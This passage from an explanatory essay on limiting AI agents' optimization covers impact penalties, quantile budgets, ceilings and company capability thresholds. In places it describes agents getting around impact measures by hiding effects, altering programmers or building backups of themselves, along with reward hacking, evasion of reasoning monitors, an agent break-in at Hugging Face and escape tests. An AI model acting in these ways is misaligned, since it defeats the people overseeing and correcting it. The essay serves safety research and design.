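| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
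|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy | 28% | higher |
| Remove cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The penalty reduced side effects on every task and clearly lowered reward on only one. But the researchers tested the agents in their training environments. A crude penalty on any change from the starting state reduced side effects even further on two tasks without random changes, but agents trained with it usually earned no reward on the task that had random changes. When Turner and colleagues raised the attainable-utility penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving.

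### Experiments with language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models on text versions of a set of gridworlds. The prompts showed the board and the available moves but didn't mention the goal or any safety rule. In the task with the box, the models' hidden scores, which take safety into account, were 6.4 to 9.5 points below their visible scores, out of a maximum of about 45. This result describes the models' default behavior and doesn't show whether they would respect a stated limit on effects.

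Good scores may also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got the highest safety score in a test of whether agents avoid interruption, but only because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect. A better model might understand the square and avoid it.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. They replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from other models, called overseers. If qᵢ(a) is overseer i's score for action a and a₀ is a cautious default action, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

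U(a) − λ · Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where U is the agent's own score. After a violation λ rises, and after a clean step it falls, so that the violation rate moves towards a chosen target.

They tested this on text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark about ethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw matters such as harm and honesty. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

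| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

Moderate caution barely reduced the reward, but the 5% target reduced it by over a quarter. Separate calls to Sonnet labelled which actions were violations, so the violation rates are only as reliable as those labels.

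The overseers' scores don't depend on what the agent could achieve, so they avoid one way the ceiling can drift. But λ changes constantly, so the method controls the average violation rate rather than capping any single effect. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. If λ starts at zero, their guarantee allows the rate to exceed the target by at least 1/T after T steps. With a target of 1 in 10,000, the permitted rate after 1,000 steps would still be at least 11 in 10,000, and the controller would tighten only after a harm had occurred.

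### Ways around an impact measure

The stepwise baseline removes the reason to undo an effect later, because no later action can reduce the accumulated penalty. An agent could still arrange the offset in advance, for instance by starting a process that will hide the effects of its next action. One proposed fix is to reject any step that doesn't bring the task closer to completion than doing nothing would, but this may also rule out useful precautions, such as making a backup. Since penalties only accumulate, an agent that takes a service offline for repairs is penalized again for bringing it back, so the task reward has to include the restart.

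Interference can also be more elaborate than moving sushi. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that alters its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing. A stepwise baseline helps because it treats the programmers' latest decisions as part of the current situation. But an agent that plans over several tasks may still gain by making the world more predictable now, so that its later actions seem to change less.

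If an AI's impact is measured against what would happen if it did nothing, delegation can hide that impact. Arbital credits Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, with an example in which two AIs receive the same task and each will finish it if the other stops. Suppose the task changes 1,000 records. If either AI did nothing, the other would change all 1,000, so each calculates its own impact as zero. An agent could create this situation by building a backup of itself.

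Attainable utility preservation should penalize building the backup if the backup makes the agent better at many goals. But once the backup exists, its future work becomes part of the baseline. The company could instead compare the combined work of all its agents with a world in which they all stop, much as it has to add up spending across copies. To do this, it would have to know about every agent, including those that its agents have started.

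A measure also misses any effect that the agent's model doesn't predict. If the model leaves out the customers who depend on a service, shutting the service down may appear harmless. A more detailed model can cause the opposite problem. Almost any action eventually changes the weather a little, so a measure that counts every affected air molecule may give every action the maximum score. Under a penalty, the agent would then behave as if impact didn't matter, since every option would receive the same penalty. A hard cap below the maximum score would stop the agent from acting at all, which would make it useless but much safer.

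Counting only foreseeable effects would avoid this, but it might also permit releasing a poison without knowing whom it will hurt, a concern raised on Arbital.

### Capping impact instead of minimizing it

Arbital's *Mild optimization* argues that an agent made to minimize its impact will search through strange plans to remove the last trace of it, and may find a plan that exploits a flaw in the impact measure.

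Suppose that one in a million of the reference policy's plans does enormous damage but scores zero because of such a flaw, while every other plan scores at least 1 unit. An agent that minimizes impact will always choose the harmful plan. Suppose instead that the agent accepts any plan below 5 units and picks among them in proportion to their probability under the reference policy. If a tenth of the reference policy's plans qualify, it picks the harmful one on average once in 100,000 tasks.

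An agent that maximizes its proxy reward beneath a ceiling will still favour plans whose impact the measure underestimates, because they let it do more for the same measured impact. Arbital therefore recommends getting the impact "pretty low" and also optimizing only mildly, which is a reason to combine a ceiling with a quantile budget.

### Tasks that are meant to change a lot

Some tasks are worth doing only because they change a great deal. A cap of 50 records would prevent the company from converting 10 million customer records to a new format. Penalizing increases in ability can also block useful work, since a better tool helps with many goals. The operator therefore has to exempt the intended change.

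Deciding where the exemption ends is difficult. In Arbital's example, an AI has to paint every car pink. People will notice, and the AI shouldn't prevent them from noticing in order to reduce its impact. But if the exemption covers everything that follows from pink cars, it also covers paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves. One proposal is to allow the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. That fails for shutting down a nuclear plant, where the operator wants less radiation to escape than in a typical shutdown.

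For the database, the company could exempt changes to the format of one field in one table for one night, and keep the ordinary cap on everything else. This works because its staff can describe the intended result in advance and check it afterwards. They can't do that for open-ended work such as medical research, where separating acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones requires the value judgements that a general impact measure was supposed to avoid. Arbital suggests using the measure more modestly in these cases, to rank a plan's effects by size so that people can review the largest before the agent acts.

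## Choosing and combining the limits

When model C arrives, the company is running model B at q = 0.01, which puts the bound on tampering exactly at the company's tolerance of 1 in 10,000. The company should keep B running until it has worked through six steps, because switching to C with the same settings would raise the bound to 1 in 1,000.

1. Name the harm and decide how much of it is acceptable. For tampering, the tolerance might be a probability, such as 1 in 10,000. For wrong payments, an expected sum of money per task makes more sense. A ceiling on the size of losses helps with a tolerance in money, but not with one that counts every incident however small.

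2. Measure the harm on model C without optimization, and use the upper 95% limit. Showing that p is no higher than 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs. If the company can afford only 30,000, the limit equals the tolerance and forces q up to 1, even if C is really ten times safer.

3. Work out whether any budget remains and what it is worth. With p at 1 in 100,000, q must be at least 0.1. By the earlier estimate, C then scores 3.75 and B 3.67, so the upgrade gains almost nothing. A KL penalty can stay in place to keep training stable, but it shouldn't carry the guarantee.

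4. Test weaker references, including B. The best candidate has the lowest ratio of harm rate to useful rate, p/s, provided the company can afford the extra attempts. Model C can still judge B's work.

5. Set ceilings on money, permissions and effects, then recalculate q, because a ceiling can change how much selection is safe.

6. Decide in advance what will trigger the next review.

If steps 3 to 5 produce nothing better than the present arrangement, B stays in service.

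A new model or tool should trigger a review of the limits, but reviews should also happen on a fixed schedule, since prices and outside systems change even if the agent doesn't. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk. A six-month schedule would suit a spending cap too, because at the price declines that Gundlach and colleagues found, $100 buys two to three times as much after half a year.

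Incidents should bring the review forward. If the tampering rate were really 1 in 10,000, the chance of two or more cases in a given 1,000 tasks would be about 1 in 200, so a second case within that span is a good reason to stop the agent.

The possible responses also differ in how an operator would find out that one had failed.

| Response | What it holds constant | What the operator must measure | Cost in usefulness | How failure shows |
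|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller quantile budget (larger q) | The bound p/q on a named harm | p for every new reference | Less gain from selection, and none once p reaches ε | More incidents than the tolerance allows, perhaps only after thousands of tasks |
| Smaller KL budget | The limit on average departure from the reference | p, and the divergence over whole episodes | Nearly all the gain, if the budget has to certify a rare harm | A rare behaviour becomes common while the divergence stays within budget |
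| Weaker reference | p, for the same tasks and tools | p and s for each candidate | More attempts per task and a more accurate proxy | More bad work passes the tests |
| Resource cap | Money, time or tokens per task | The least that the harm would take | Long tasks fail | Tasks that used to exceed the cap now fit under it |
| Effect cap | The size of the counted effect | How much damage the permitted changes could do | Large legitimate changes need exemptions | Damage out of proportion to the count |
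| Impact measure | The permitted score, but not what it stands for | The scores of known harmful actions | The agent may do nothing | Those actions score lower after an upgrade |

### Combining a budget with a ceiling

A quantile budget limits how likely a harm becomes, but not how large it is. A ceiling limits the size but not the likelihood. Let L be the most that any one task can lose, and let k be the expected loss per task under the reference policy with that ceiling in force. If losses are never negative, Taylor's theorem keeps the quantilizer's expected loss at or below k/q. The ceiling keeps every loss, and therefore the average, at or below L. Together they give

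expected loss ≤ min(k/q, L)

The two bounds are equal when q = k/L. When q is smaller, the quantile adds no worst-case protection. For example, if the expected loss is $100 and the ceiling is $10,000, k/L is 0.01, so an operator who sets q to 0.001 is relying on the ceiling alone.

Suppose each instance of tampering costs the company $1 million, because a faulty change reaches every customer, and tasks without tampering cost it nothing. Model C tampers once in 100,000 tasks, so k is $10. At q = 0.1, the expected loss is at most $100 per task, which is the old tolerance of 1 in 10,000 expressed in money.

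Now suppose the company releases each change to 1% of its customers first, and can always withdraw a faulty one before it goes further. The loss is then at most $10,000, and k falls to $0.10. For the same $100 bound, q can be as small as 0.001. The gain from selection rises from 1.75 to 3.37 standard deviations, but sampling whole attempts would take at least 1,000 per task instead of 10. The quantile still helps, since the ceiling alone would allow an expected loss of $10,000. A KL budget of 4.6 nats would help much less, because model C's harm rate could still reach 46%, for an expected loss of $4,600 even with the ceiling.

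The smaller q does make tampering more likely, raising the bound on its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Over 10,000 tasks, the worst case changes from an average of one $1 million loss to an average of a hundred $10,000 losses. The expected total is the same, but the company could stop the agent after the fifth small loss, having lost $50,000. If the company objects to tampering itself and not just to the cost, the ceiling doesn't help and q has to stay at 0.1. An agent has only one q, so it has to be the largest value that any of the harms requires.

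The company also becomes more dependent on the ceiling. If one faulty change in ten goes unnoticed in the trial and reaches everyone, k rises to $1.09 and the bound to $1,090. If the trial catches nothing, the bound is $10,000 per task, a hundred times what the company accepted. Before reducing q, the company should plant some faults and count how many the trial catches.

A ceiling allows a much smaller q only when rare, very large losses make up most of k. Suppose model C also causes an ordinary $10,000 loss once in 1,000 tasks. Then k is $20 without the ceiling and $10.10 with it, so q can fall only from 0.2 to about 0.1.

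A ceiling can also make a model acceptable when no quantile budget could. Model D's expected loss from tampering is $1,000 per task before any optimization, which already exceeds the $100 limit. The $10,000 ceiling reduces that loss to $10, so q = 0.1 meets the limit. But if each model's average score is one standard deviation above the last one's, as assumed earlier, D would reach a total of 4.75 and C would reach 5.37, so the company would still do better with C.

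### Where optimization turns harmful

All of this assumes that an operator can calculate what limit to set. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will start to do harm, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a "principled limit".

A trained model never exactly meets its training objective, because the model is finite, the training data are only a sample, and training ends before it finds the best solution. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want.

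Maier and colleagues then draw on theorems about training that selects harder and harder for the proxy. The outcome depends on whether extreme values are more common in the true goal or in the error, which is the gap between the proxy and the goal. If they are more common in the true goal, selection keeps helping. As extreme errors become relatively more common, selection first stops helping and then does harm, in the worst case without limit. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can tell beforehand which case applies. They add that strong optimization favours agents that resist correction, so a developer who optimizes too strongly may not be able to undo it.

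This is a good argument for having some limit when a mistake would be permanent, but it is weaker when developers can see and undo the mistake. For example, Khalaf and colleagues' search for the hacking threshold works if someone can judge the results and slightly overshooting the threshold does no lasting damage.

Maier and colleagues also call the harmful case a plausible default, but this is a judgement. The theorems cover particular families of distributions. A proxy leaves so many things unconstrained that large errors are to be expected, but that doesn't establish how common extreme errors are. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed.

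The argument is much less useful for deciding where to set the limit. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or using a model too small to be optimized beyond a certain point. But nobody can measure that margin without knowing where the turning point is. An operator choosing between q = 0.5 and q = 0.01 can't tell from this argument whether either is past it. Even q = 1 isn't obviously safe, because the reference policy is also a product of training.

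The quantile bound, p/q, avoids this difficulty because it holds wherever the turning point lies. It also applies to the theorems' setting, where training picks from the best fraction α of possible models, which is quantilization over models instead of actions. If training without this selection would produce a dangerous model with probability p, training with it does so with probability at most p/α. Measuring p for whole training runs of large models would be too expensive for anyone, but an operator can at least try to measure it for an agent's actions on ordinary tasks.

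### Fixed and adjustable limits

Not knowing the turning point is also a reason to adjust a limit as evidence comes in. If a new model makes fewer mistakes and p falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the rule q = p/ε lets q fall from 0.1 to 0.01, a gain of 0.91 standard deviations. A limit fixed at 0.1 would miss that gain.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI made a similar case on a much larger scale. It proposed limits on how far the most advanced AI may exceed human abilities, to be adjusted as confidence in safety techniques increases and people's own capabilities grow. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI also argued that shared standards would let a cautious company slow down without falling behind its competitors. This matters because a company is more likely to abandon a limit that puts it alone at a disadvantage.

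Others want a limit that developers can't adjust. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Developers with a profitable model ready for release would find a ban harder to argue against than an adjustable threshold. But someone would still have to decide which models are too powerful, which requires much the same measurements as setting an adjustable threshold.

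Where a mistake could be permanent, the earlier rule for capability scores suits any adjustable limit. The company can tighten the limit in response to a warning sign, but can loosen it only on the basis of a new direct measurement of p. It could also let someone who isn't responsible for releasing the new model decide whether to loosen the limit.

### Company capability thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic already have policies that resemble a capability-indexed budget, although they adjust safeguards and schedules instead of q.

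Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

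The framework therefore indexes what a model can do in a particular field, not how often it does harm. It also has no formula for turning the index into a limit. An internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, with oversight from a board committee. This lets them consider kinds of evidence that a formula would leave out, but outsiders can't recalculate the result as they could with q = p/ε.

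Tightening the limits took time and compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning moves a model away from its reference, so the paused models could move no further during that time. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

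OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, before OpenAI declared Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what changed afterwards. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape the containment. It relies most on containment and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave. This resembles the combination of limits described above, with strict ceilings at first and wider access as evidence about the model accumulates.

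Capability thresholds also can't distinguish between models that have all passed the highest one. GPT-6.2 Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity too, and the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, points out that OpenAI has no higher level to test for. He judges the new model moderately more capable at hacking. OpenAI also found that it showed more signs of recognizing evaluations and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI restricted access to the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals, but the new model's cybersecurity rating was the same as the old one's.

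OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, though it still used the High and Critical levels for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its proposal of November 30 adds a different index, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity changes more gradually between models than a pass rate on a set of tasks, which can jump from 0% to 100%.

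But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code. The missed improvements are the more serious problem for an operator, because a model could become much better at carrying out a harmful plan after learning to reason for longer, with no change in its perplexity.

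OpenAI therefore wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. It suggests that the test for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This is sensible because harms that monitors miss make p look lower than it is. OpenAI has not set a number for the threshold.

OpenAI also has a framework for EU law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Unlike the *Preparedness Framework*, it depends on legal thresholds for computing power. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but the same amount can produce a more capable model as training methods improve.

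Most of Anthropic's measures in late 2026 are delays. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, the company delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It will also wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days.

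This waiting period is an absolute cap. With a 14-day wait, a company could complete at most 26 rounds a year of using each new model to help build the next. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it could complete only four to six. The wait doesn't limit how much each round improves the model, so it may become less protective as AI contributes more to the work. Global News reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

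*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes legislation that would link progress to safety more directly. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), one of the proposal's five principles is a power to block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities pass certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards. At the start of December 2026, this legislation and OpenAI's shared thresholds were still proposals.

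An operator that buys a model can use the developer's rating as a reason to start its own review, but it can't use the rating to set q, because the rating doesn't measure p. If the operator moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the cybersecurity rating would stay at Critical, but the operator would still have to measure p again.
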